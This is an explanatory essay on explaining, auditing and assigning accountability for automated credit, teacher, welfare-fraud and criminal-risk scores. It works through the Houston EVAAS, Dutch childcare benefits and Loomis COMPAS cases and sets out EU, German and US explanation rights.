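# Explaining and auditing automated risk and quality scores in organisations

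## What automated scores are and who has to answer for them

An automated score is a number or grade that a computer system gives to a person, a case or a document to express a predicted risk or a judged quality. Banks use scores to help decide on loans, courts to help decide on bail and parole, school districts to rate teachers, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. Often a reviewer, a member of staff who sees the score, makes or confirms the decision. The scored person, whom the score describes and the decision affects, may never see the score. Anyone who wants to hold an organisation to account for a score has to ask whether the organisation can give correct reasons for it, whether an outsider can test it, and whether somebody has to answer for it when it is wrong.

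### From data to decision

Mara Lind, an invented applicant, asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. She has a steady salary, one missed card payment last year, and only two years of credit history, because she moved from abroad. Her application passes through a chain much like the one described for a bank loan in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide to governing AI systems in companies.

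The chain starts when the bank chooses what to predict, long before Mara applies. The bank wants long-term profit, but old customer files don't record it, so its developers use the files' record of whether each borrower fell three months behind within two years. Next they choose the inputs, in this case card transactions and credit records. A learning algorithm then searches the records of past borrowers for patterns that go with repayment or default. It produces a model, in effect a long formula that turns one customer's inputs into a probability of default. For Mara that probability is 12%, which is her score. The bank has set its cut-off, the score at which its treatment of a case changes, at 10%, so the system recommends refusal. A loan officer (the reviewer) reads the recommendation and makes the decision.

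People make choices at every step, including steps that look technical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, points out that picking a cut-off is a value judgement. With a lower cut-off, a court flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more of those who will not. The bank can use data to estimate how many correct and mistaken flags to expect at 10% or at 15%, but it still has to decide which mistakes it would rather make.

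The choice of which outcome to predict can do more damage than any later decision. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that American health systems used to find the patients with the greatest care needs. Many predicted the cost of care instead, because costs, unlike needs, are recorded. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it identified for extra help were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. Checking how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed these disparities.

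If the model is well calibrated, meaning that predicted and observed rates agree, about twelve of every hundred applicants with Mara's score of 12% will default and the other 88 will repay. If the bank refuses all hundred, those 88 are false positives, people whom the system flagged as bad risks but who would have repaid. The refusals may still make commercial sense, since one default can cost more than several good loans earn. But the bank can be wrong about Mara even when the model has no fault, and a reviewer who reads "high risk" as "will default" has misread the score.

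*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment system that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which about 0.08% are fraudulent, and automatically blocks suspicious ones unless an analyst overrides it. The system catches 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent. At those rates, it would block roughly 3,900 payments a day, more than 1,100 of them legitimate. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a system, because one that let every payment through would be right 99.92% of the time.

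Researchers who compare court tools therefore often use the area under the curve, which measures how well a score separates people who reoffend from those who do not across all possible cut-offs. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite put six American pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73, which is better than chance but far from perfect. The area under the curve does not measure calibration, so a tool can rank defendants well and still give percentages that are far too high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration.

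### Risk scores and quality scores

Mara's score is a risk score. It predicts an event that the bank can later observe, so in principle the bank can check its scores by waiting two years and counting how many borrowers repaid. But if the bank refuses Mara a loan, nobody learns whether she would have repaid, so the count omits the cases where false positives would show up. The same problem arises when a judge keeps a defendant in jail.

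The event may also be a stand-in for what people care about. In COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. As Jacobs and Wallach note, that definition counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest. Still, two people who check the file will agree on whether an arrest happened.

A quality score rates something that has no agreed true value, such as teaching, a grant application or a customer-service call, so no later event can settle whether the score was right. One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is EVAAS, a system that school districts across the United States have used to rate teachers. It treats a pupil's test score as roughly the district average plus the effects of the pupil's present and past teachers, each weighted by that teacher's share of the teaching time. It then estimates each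 teacher's effect from many such scores. Even if the statistics were faultless and the model predicted next year's test results well, that would not establish that a gain in test scores is what people mean by good teaching.

So the checks have to be indirect. An obvious one is whether the score stays stable when the thing it rates has presumably not changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which a model of this general type gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another check is whether the score agrees with other judgements. Sarah Wysocki, also a teacher in O'Neil's book, received a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. Two teachers prove little about the average rating, but Clifford's case is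 the stronger evidence, because his scores are hard to defend on any view of teaching. Wysocki's case shows only that two measures disagree, and there is no authoritative third measure to show which is wrong.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a measure captures the idea it is named after. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists six aspects of it that go back to Samuel Messick: the content of the measure, the theory behind it, its structure, whether it carries over to other populations and settings, whether it predicts outside criteria, and what follows from using it. According to the textbook, people who build models know the test against outside criteria best. That test covers much of what needs checking in Mara's score, but the other five aspects matter far more for a teacher's score, and assessing them takes argument as well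 as computation.

A university could make its scores easier to check by predicting which applicants will graduate instead of rating their applications. This would replace a quality score with a risk score, but whether an applicant will graduate is a different question from the one the admissions staff had been asking.

### Explainability, auditability and accountability

Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell a given person, correctly and intelligibly, why a score came out as it did. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, report that the term has no common definition. American bank regulators describe it in terms of how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD describes it as enabling the people affected to understand an outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use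 "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside. The US standards institute NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising, uses "explainability" for how and "interpretability" for why. A contract that only demands an "explainable" model therefore leaves most of the requirement undefined.

Auditability is the degree to which an independent person can reconstruct and test how an organisation produced its scores and decisions. It depends on the organisation keeping data, logs and model versions, and on the auditor having access to them. *AuditMAI* (2024) describes it as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering concrete audit questions. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, stress that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable,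 although both help the auditor.

Accountability is a relation between people or institutions. The most useful definition for this field comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this view, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to read it or respond to it.

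A system can have any one of these without the others. Suppose that three banks refuse Mara:

- North Bank uses a scorecard, which gives points for each criterion and adds them up. The officer shows her exactly where she lost points. But the bank keeps no records that an outsider could test, and it answers to no one for its refusals.
- South Bank uses a model too large for anyone to follow and stores every input, version and score. An independent tester could rerun her case and measure the errors across all applicants. Nobody can tell Mara why she scored 12%, and nobody has to act on what the tester finds.
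- West Bank buys its scores from a supplier that discloses nothing, and it keeps no logs. Its head of lending must, however, appear before a regulator that can question him and fine the bank.

West Bank is the debatable case. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, so it would presumably deny that West Bank has any accountability. On Bovens's definition, accountability exists because the head of lending has to answer and may suffer for answering badly, even though he has very little information to answer with. It seems better to call this poor accountability than none, because the threat of a fine gives the bank a reason to demand records from its supplier.

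When a score goes wrong, the bank is still the actor that answers to Mara and the regulator. Caetano and colleagues compare lines of authority inside companies with and without automated decisions. Without them, the board instructs managers and managers instruct front-line staff, who deal with customers and use some discretion. With them, managers instruct developers, who build the system that deals with customers. Managers may not be used to stating a goal as precisely as software requires, and developers may know little about lending. Inside the bank, managers can answer for the outcome and the cut-off, developers for the data and the model, and the loan officer for the decision itself. The software cannot answer for anything because it cannot justify its conduct or face consequences.

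### Why scores are opaque

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three forms of opacity that people tend to group together as "the black box". The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is the observer's lack of technical knowledge. The third comes from how machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients for signs of opioid misuse, is a case of secrecy. Caetano and colleagues cite a press report of a study in which 20% of the system's erroneous flags fell on cancer patients, who often see several specialists as part of their care. Doctors could not find out whether the proprietary model allowed for this, so disclosure would have helped them. It would help Mara less if the bank gave her a page of regression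 coefficients, because she would need training or someone to explain them. Neither disclosure nor training would do much to explain the fraud system described above, whose model combines 250 decision trees and uses 87 inputs. An expert with the complete file could trace one payment through every tree and still be unable to explain the result in a sentence.

Scores used in criminal courts can be opaque even when the models behind them are simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most criminal-justice tools in use rely on older, fairly simple statistics, and they could identify only one advanced machine-learning system among them. Attempts to reconstruct one tool, COMPAS, suggest that it computes something close to a weighted sum. Its maker publishes only limited documentation, so most of its opacity seems to come from secrecy, which a court could end by making disclosure a condition of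 purchase.

### What reviewers, scored people and auditors need

The loan officer must decide whether to follow Mara's score. She needs to know what drove it and what it left out, because she may have information the model lacks, such as a letter from Mara's former bank abroad. She may also depart from a sound score because she is tired or put off by Mara's manner. The best-known danger is over-reliance, which means following a wrong score when the reviewer could have noticed the error. Caetano and colleagues trace many harms to such unwarranted trust. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that American judges often override the scores, and that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

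An explanation that helps the officer clear her queue may be useless to Mara, who has to understand the refusal well enough to spot a wrong entry in her file, challenge the decision, or do better next time. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) makes this distinction between decision makers and decision subjects, and adds that contesting a decision is hardest where the decision maker has no incentive to take the subject's side.

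An auditor must be able to test the whole system, including the cases that nobody complained about. A thousand correct explanations of individual refusals would not reveal that the bank rejects creditworthy newcomers twice as often as other creditworthy applicants. To detect this, the auditor needs the records of all applicants and evidence that nobody has altered them. In the fraud case, compliance officers and regulators also need tamper-evident logs to reconstruct a blocking decision, while analysts need readable reasons that help them override decisions correctly.

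Explaining a model means describing how it behaves in general, and explaining one score means identifying what produced it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly want the general explanation, while customers want to understand their own results. Some models, such as scorecards and explainable boosting machines (which add up one learned curve per input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs), are simple enough for people to read both explanations directly from them. For other models, analysts produce explanations afterwards. A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, and might attribute four of Mara's twelve percentage points to her short credit history. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the result, such as that Mara would have fallen below the cut-off with €1,500 less card debt. A reason code is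 a short standard statement of a main factor that lowered a score, such as "length of credit history". Any of these explanations can sound right and be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes what the model did, which Mara cannot check from the letter she received.

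## How an opaque score weakens accountability

If Mara disputes her score, her loan officer can at least ask the bank's own developers what the model did with her file. Officials in Houston, the Netherlands and Wisconsin had no way to inspect the scores they acted on, though people's jobs, benefits and freedom were at stake. Court opinions and official inquiries document the three cases in enough detail to work out who chose what the score would measure, who could see the reasoning, who could overrule the score and who answered for the harm.

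### Houston's teacher ratings

Houston's school district began rating teachers with EVAAS scores in 2011. The vendor, the software company SAS, compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The result placed the teacher in one of five bands. A teacher scoring −2.01 fell into the lowest band and one scoring −1.99 into the next, although the teachers' expert witness saw no meaningful difference between the two.

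The Houston Independent School District decided that progress in test scores would stand for effective teaching. In 2012 it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it also judged principals by whether the district met that goal. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district reported "exiting" between 20% and 25% of these teachers in each of the three school years to 2014.

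SAS kept the code and methods behind its scores secret from Houston's teachers and, as Education Week (2017) reported, from the district. The district neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but still could not reproduce the scores.

Formally, a hearing officer could overrule a dismissal. The district argued that the score was only one factor, which the officer might or might not consider. Judge Stephen Smith wrote that, given the district's official policies, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score. Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

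The teachers argued that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something like a secure job. Smith compared them to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests that could not be repeated because the urine samples no longer existed. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals, and Smith agreed that the teachers needed a chance to test their scores. He did not think SAS had to give up its secrets, and wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact.

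The ruling was narrower than people often suggest when they cite it. Smith only refused to throw out the due process claim before trial, and he dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He read the Constitution as allowing governments to use "blunt tools". The district still faced a claim because teachers could not check the calculations, regardless of whether the scores measured anything useful.

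The parties settled before trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers cannot independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The suit, in which SAS was not a defendant, had sought an end to the practice rather than damages. The terms that AFT lists include nothing for teachers who had already left.

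### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. From 2013 it scored applications by the risk that they were inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that developers had built by comparing past correct and incorrect applications. The model added up points for several dozen risk factors. The tax office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official and suspended the parents' payments in the meantime.

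The official reading an application received no information about why it had scored high. By Amnesty's description, the model calculated each score in a way similar to a scorecard, so the tax office could perhaps have listed the factors that added the most points. Explaining how the model worked in general would have been harder, because it contained a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked over time.

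One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened an investigation after a tip in April 2017. In July 2020 it concluded that the tax office had used nationality in a discriminatory way, in a scheme that by its count served about 583,000 households. The Dutch government accepted this but stressed that the authority had not found discrimination by ethnicity or race. Amnesty calls the practice racial profiling. The government also told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to believe because the lack of Dutch citizenship raised the score. Amnesty took much of its account of the model from the authority's report, so the two should not count as independent confirmation of how the model worked.

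Officials could in principle clear a family, but officials who don't know why they were sent a file can only look for something wrong with it. Under the Dutch rules, a missing signature or a late payment to the childcare provider was enough for the tax office to reclaim everything it had paid. The office also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, it refused to tell them. If it had labelled them fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and so denied them repayment by instalments.

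The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised victims at least €30,000 each. Earlier that month, according to a newspaper report that Amnesty International cites, prosecutors had decided against a criminal investigation of the tax office. The cabinet took responsibility for the affair as a whole by resigning, but this did not settle who should have kept citizenship out of the model.

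Amnesty points out that the model did not cause the whole affair. Many of these families would still have been ruined by the same repayment rules even if the score had been perfectly readable. The argument over such systems continues. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

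Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A COMPAS risk assessment rated him high risk on all three of its scales. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley recounts that the trial judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

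The company Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment, so the court was using the score for a purpose Northpointe had not intended. The Department of Corrections had warned in Loomis's file that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long.

Loomis could check 21 questions and answers about his record, including the number of his past arrests, but neither he nor the judge could see how Northpointe weighted them. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought being a man counted as a risk factor, while the state said the system only compared men with men and women with women. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, but did not establish which account was right.

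The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores, within limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing a score must also include written warnings that Northpointe keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The warnings must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers had not developed it for sentencing.

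Bradley expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give the score, but it is hard to see how they would. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is likely to be too high or too low, or by how much. The judge then has a reason for caution but no way to act on it except to ignore the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the opinion but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how the tool worked, and the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

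The Wisconsin judge had clearer power to overrule the score than the officials in the other two cases. He also had to answer for the sentence on appeal, and he later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. That may be true, but nobody can check it by rerunning the hearing without the score.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in *Secret Algorithms Threaten the Rule of Law*, compares a secret score to evidence from an anonymous expert whom the defendant cannot cross-examine. He proposes "qualified transparency", in which selected experts examine the protected code and data. This would answer the trade-secret objection and let someone test whether the tool works. It would help an individual less, unless the experts also recalculated that person's score.

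According to UA.News' *In Poland, refusal to disclose recidivism risk algorithm challenged*, a human rights foundation asked the Polish justice ministry in December 2025 for the code, factors and weights of a system that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The ministry refused, and the foundation went to court. A senior judge who handles such cases answered the concerns much as Wisconsin's court had, saying that the reports do not bind judges.

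### How responsibility gets lost

Vendor secrecy is the most obvious way an opaque score weakens accountability. James O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, argues that it makes a decision nearly impossible for an individual to challenge and puts the burden of proof on the party with the least information. Houston is a partial exception, since secrecy gave the teachers their best legal argument. But making that argument succeed took over three years, expert witnesses and a union with more than 6,100 members, none of which a single parent in a dispute with the tax office had.

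Organisations usually answer that a person makes the final decision. That person is a safeguard only if they can find out when the score is wrong. The Dutch official had the authority to clear a family but no explanation of the score to examine, and the hearing officer in Houston was given a score that even the district could not verify. Calling either of them a safeguard lets an organisation claim that a person checked the result, when that person could only approve it or guess.

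Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as more people share it, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. In Houston, SAS could say that it had not dismissed anyone, the district could say that it had not calculated the scores, and a principal could blame the district's goal. Each excuse is partly true, but together they leave nobody responsible for correcting a teacher's wrong score.

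When something goes badly wrong, the last person who touched the case may then get the blame. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, even if the operator had little control over it. Her main examples were accidents involving a nuclear plant and an airliner. The three cases here offer her argument little direct support, because the blame mostly went to those higher up, a school district and a cabinet. Mara's bank looks more exposed to the problem, because the refusal carries the loan officer's name but not the names of the people who chose the target and the cut-off.

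### The case for the stored model

Human discretion is opaque too, so these decisions were not necessarily safer in human hands. Bradley complains that courts and prisons often leave important questions to a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice, without any tested facts. People may also hide their motives or not know them. In the Netherlands, officials rather than the risk model decided to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with that nationality.

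Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that we hold machines to a stricter standard of explanation than people. We accept a judge's explanation in terms of what she believed and was trying to achieve, without asking what happened in her brain, and they argue that we should not demand far more of a machine. People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. Mara's loan officer might say that he refused her because her income looked unreliable, when in fact her accent had put him off.

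Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, go further and argue that a model can be easier to examine than a person. An investigator can inspect the outcome its builders chose to predict and the data they supplied. She can also run experiments, such as changing the credit history in Mara's file from two years to ten, leaving everything else alone and seeing what happens to the score. She can repeat this for ten thousand applicants within hours. If she asked the loan officer what he would have done with a longer credit history, he would be guessing. Journalists ran similar experiments on Rotterdam's welfare score after obtaining the model. Amsterdam dropped its Smart Check welfare model after a pilot.

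This is a strong argument, and Loomis's case illustrates it well. A tester with full access to COMPAS could have measured how much gender or an extra arrest changed the score, but not how much the score affected the judge's decision.

But the argument depends on conditions that Kleinberg and colleagues also take seriously. The score has to be auditable, and the records have to show what the model was meant to predict. In Houston, the model was presumably on the vendor's computers, where it was no help to the teachers. The tests also have to cover the whole decision. A bank that tests its model also has to test what its loan officers do with the scores, which is harder. And somebody must be obliged to stop or change the system when it fails the tests.

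Even then, testing has limits. O'Sullivan points out that a system can have statistically fair error rates and still serve a punitive policy. It is also reasonable to hold a model to a higher standard than an official, because a bad factor in a national model affects every application it scores, not just the cases one prejudiced official handles. Kleinberg and colleagues are right about what a stored model makes possible, but the scored people in these three cases lacked the access they needed to benefit from it. The argument therefore supports opening such scores to examination and does not justify keeping them closed.

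### Giving each decision an owner

An organisation can prevent much of this drift by naming an owner for each decision behind the score before anyone uses it. The owner should be one person with a deputy, since a committee recreates the problem of many hands. At Mara's bank the list might look like this:

| Decision | Owner | What the owner must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Head of lending | Explain why three months' arrears stands for a bad loan, and change the target |
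| Data | Credit data manager | Trace any input to its source, and withdraw it from the model |
| Cut-off | Chief risk officer | State the expected mistakes at 10% and at 15%, and move the cut-off |
| Overrides | Lending operations manager | Give officers the reasons and time they need, and see how often they depart from the score |
| Corrections | Complaints manager | Correct a file, order a new score, reverse a refusal and find others with the same error |

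The third column matters most because an owner without those powers is responsible only on paper. Each owner should therefore demonstrate them in a rehearsal. For example, the bank can pretend that Mara's missed card payment belonged to another customer and ask the complaints manager to correct the mistake. He has to find the entry, get her a new score and have the refusal reconsidered. If he can't because the supplier won't recalculate an individual score, the bank should change the contract or choose another supplier before it scores real applicants.

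The bank should also look at how it rewards the owners. Houston judged its principals by how many low-scoring teachers left, and the Dutch tax office needed to recover money from the people it was investigating. A lending operations manager whose bonus falls with every override will encourage few overrides, even when officers have good reasons for them.

One senior executive should then be accountable for the whole system, including anything no owner is responsible for. The bank should give loan officers the list of owners and tell applicants how to reach the complaints manager. Whenever an owner leaves or the model changes, the bank should review the list and repeat the rehearsal with the new owner or version.

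## What the law requires an organisation to explain

If Mara asks why she was turned down, her rights depend on where she lives and who calculated the score. In the European Union, they also depend on how much of the decision the loan officer actually made.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect people significantly. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

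Credit agencies could argue that neither article applied to them, because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. A German woman, known in court as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that only the lenders made decisions.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise OQ would have had no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA could have told her that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The law firm Bristows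 adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

The judges set no percentage for "strongly". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, they relied on the German court's statement that a poor SCHUFA score almost always led to a refusal. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

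Mara's bank calculates its own score, so her case differs from OQ's, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If the loan officer refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants above the cut-off, it is hard to say that the officer makes the decision. If the officer often approves such applicants after reading their letters, the decision is not solely automated. In that case, Mara can still ask for her personal data, but the GDPR does not clearly entitle her to the logic behind the score.

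So a bank that takes human review seriously may owe its applicants less explanation than one that doesn't. This makes some sense, because an officer who made the decision can explain her own reasoning. But she may have no idea why the model gave Mara 12%.

### How much detail the GDPR requires

The leading case on how much detail an explanation must give began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

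CK went back to court, where an expert listed what the agency should disclose. The list included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency told her. The judges asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation but did not adopt the expert's list. The organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which data it used. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The complexity of the model does not excuse the organisation from giving this explanation.

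The words "actually applied" in effect legally require a faithful explanation. For example, the favourable score CK received could not have explained the refusal. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference if the Austrian judges confirmed it.

The CJEU also suggested that it could be sufficiently transparent to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which CDBF's *Automated individual decision*, a Swiss commentary on the judgment, calls a good method. But if the bank told Mara only that she needed €1,500 less card debt, she would not learn that the missed card payment had counted against her, or know to check whether it was really hers. The bank would do better to list the data it used and the main reasons for the 12%, then add the counterfactual.

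An organisation that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This review procedure resembles the qualified transparency that Frank Pasquale proposed for American courts, and it would have helped the Houston teachers. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

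This remedy is slow, however, and few people would pursue it over a €10 phone contract, as CK did. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria, and the Austrian court then still had to apply the ruling to her case.

The GDPR's wording may also change. The European Commission has proposed revising Article 22 in a package of amendments on data and cybersecurity. The law firm Freshfields expects agreement on that package in the first half of 2027.

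### Germany's rules from November 2026

The SCHUFA judgment made the legality of German credit scoring uncertain. The law firm Heuking (2026) explains that scoring that decides whether someone gets a loan fell under the general ban unless one of the narrow exceptions applied. German legislators responded with a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which creates a further exception with conditions. SCHUFA has also introduced a new score that is meant to be easier to check.

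The new section is part of a consumer credit act, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), and takes effect on 20 November 2026. It covers scores that predict a person's behaviour for a decision about a contract, and credit agencies' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay. On request, whoever calculates such a score must disclose:

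- the personal data and criteria used
- the relative weights of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most
- how much the particular score can tell its user
- the scores calculated and who received them

The duty to disclose weights goes further than the CJEU did, because it lets Mara see whether her missed payment mattered more than her short credit history. The third item should make it harder to misread "high risk" as "will default". The bank must keep the information for a year. Mara can contest the decision, give her side and have a person decide.

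Section 37a also bars the use of certain data in these scores, including age, sex, name, address, social media data and payments into or out of bank accounts. Mara's bank uses card transactions. If those come from her current account, then on a plain reading of the section the bank would have to remove them. It is less clear whether the bank could keep them by relying on her consent or the needs of the contract, two GDPR exceptions that section 37a leaves in place.

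Legislators kept the absolute ban on address and account data, which the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had opposed while the law was still a draft. Bitkom argued that the ban would endanger established methods of fraud prevention and harm consumers. An industry group has an interest in keeping the data, but the argument about consumers has some merit in Mara's case. She is a newcomer with two years of credit history, and her salary payments may be the best evidence that she can repay. But a bank statement can also show visits to a doctor or donations to a church, which few applicants would expect a lender to score.

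The same act gives borrowers rights whether or not a machine made the decision alone. Under section 30, if a lender's credit check for an ordinary consumer loan includes any automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a person to step in. She can also demand a clear explanation of the check, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision, and have the lender review both the check and the refusal. The lender must tell her about these rights unprompted. They largely close the gap in protection for applicants whose loan officer had a real say in the decision.

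These lending rights implement an EU directive, so borrowers in other member states should have similar ones. Germany was late in adopting them. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) gives 20 November 2025 as the deadline for turning the directive into national law.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation beyond credit. Article 86 covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, welfare and credit. A person who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for an explanation, which must clearly describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

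Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right still applies when a human reviewer is involved. A rejected university applicant could ask what part the score played even if an admissions officer had read her whole file. The organisation that made the decision must answer her itself and cannot send her to the supplier. The supply contract is therefore important, because a university that knows nothing about how its supplier calculates scores will struggle to give a meaningful answer.

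The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same explanation, so Mara may gain little from it. The act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so customers wrongly blocked by a payment system like the one described earlier could not use Article 86. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could guide courts on how much detail the article requires.

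Its starting date is hard to establish. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and education among the uses affected.

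People probably cannot use Article 86 until December 2027, because the right covers only high-risk systems and no system will legally have that status before then. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new date as applying to the systems classified under that article. Article 86 itself is in Chapter IX, so postponing Chapter III does not by itself move it. A court could still decide that the right applies sooner, so an organisation that already scores people would be unwise to wait. Systems already on the market also get a grace period, which generally lasts until someone significantly changes their design.

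### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so there is no American equivalent of the argument over what counts as "solely automated".

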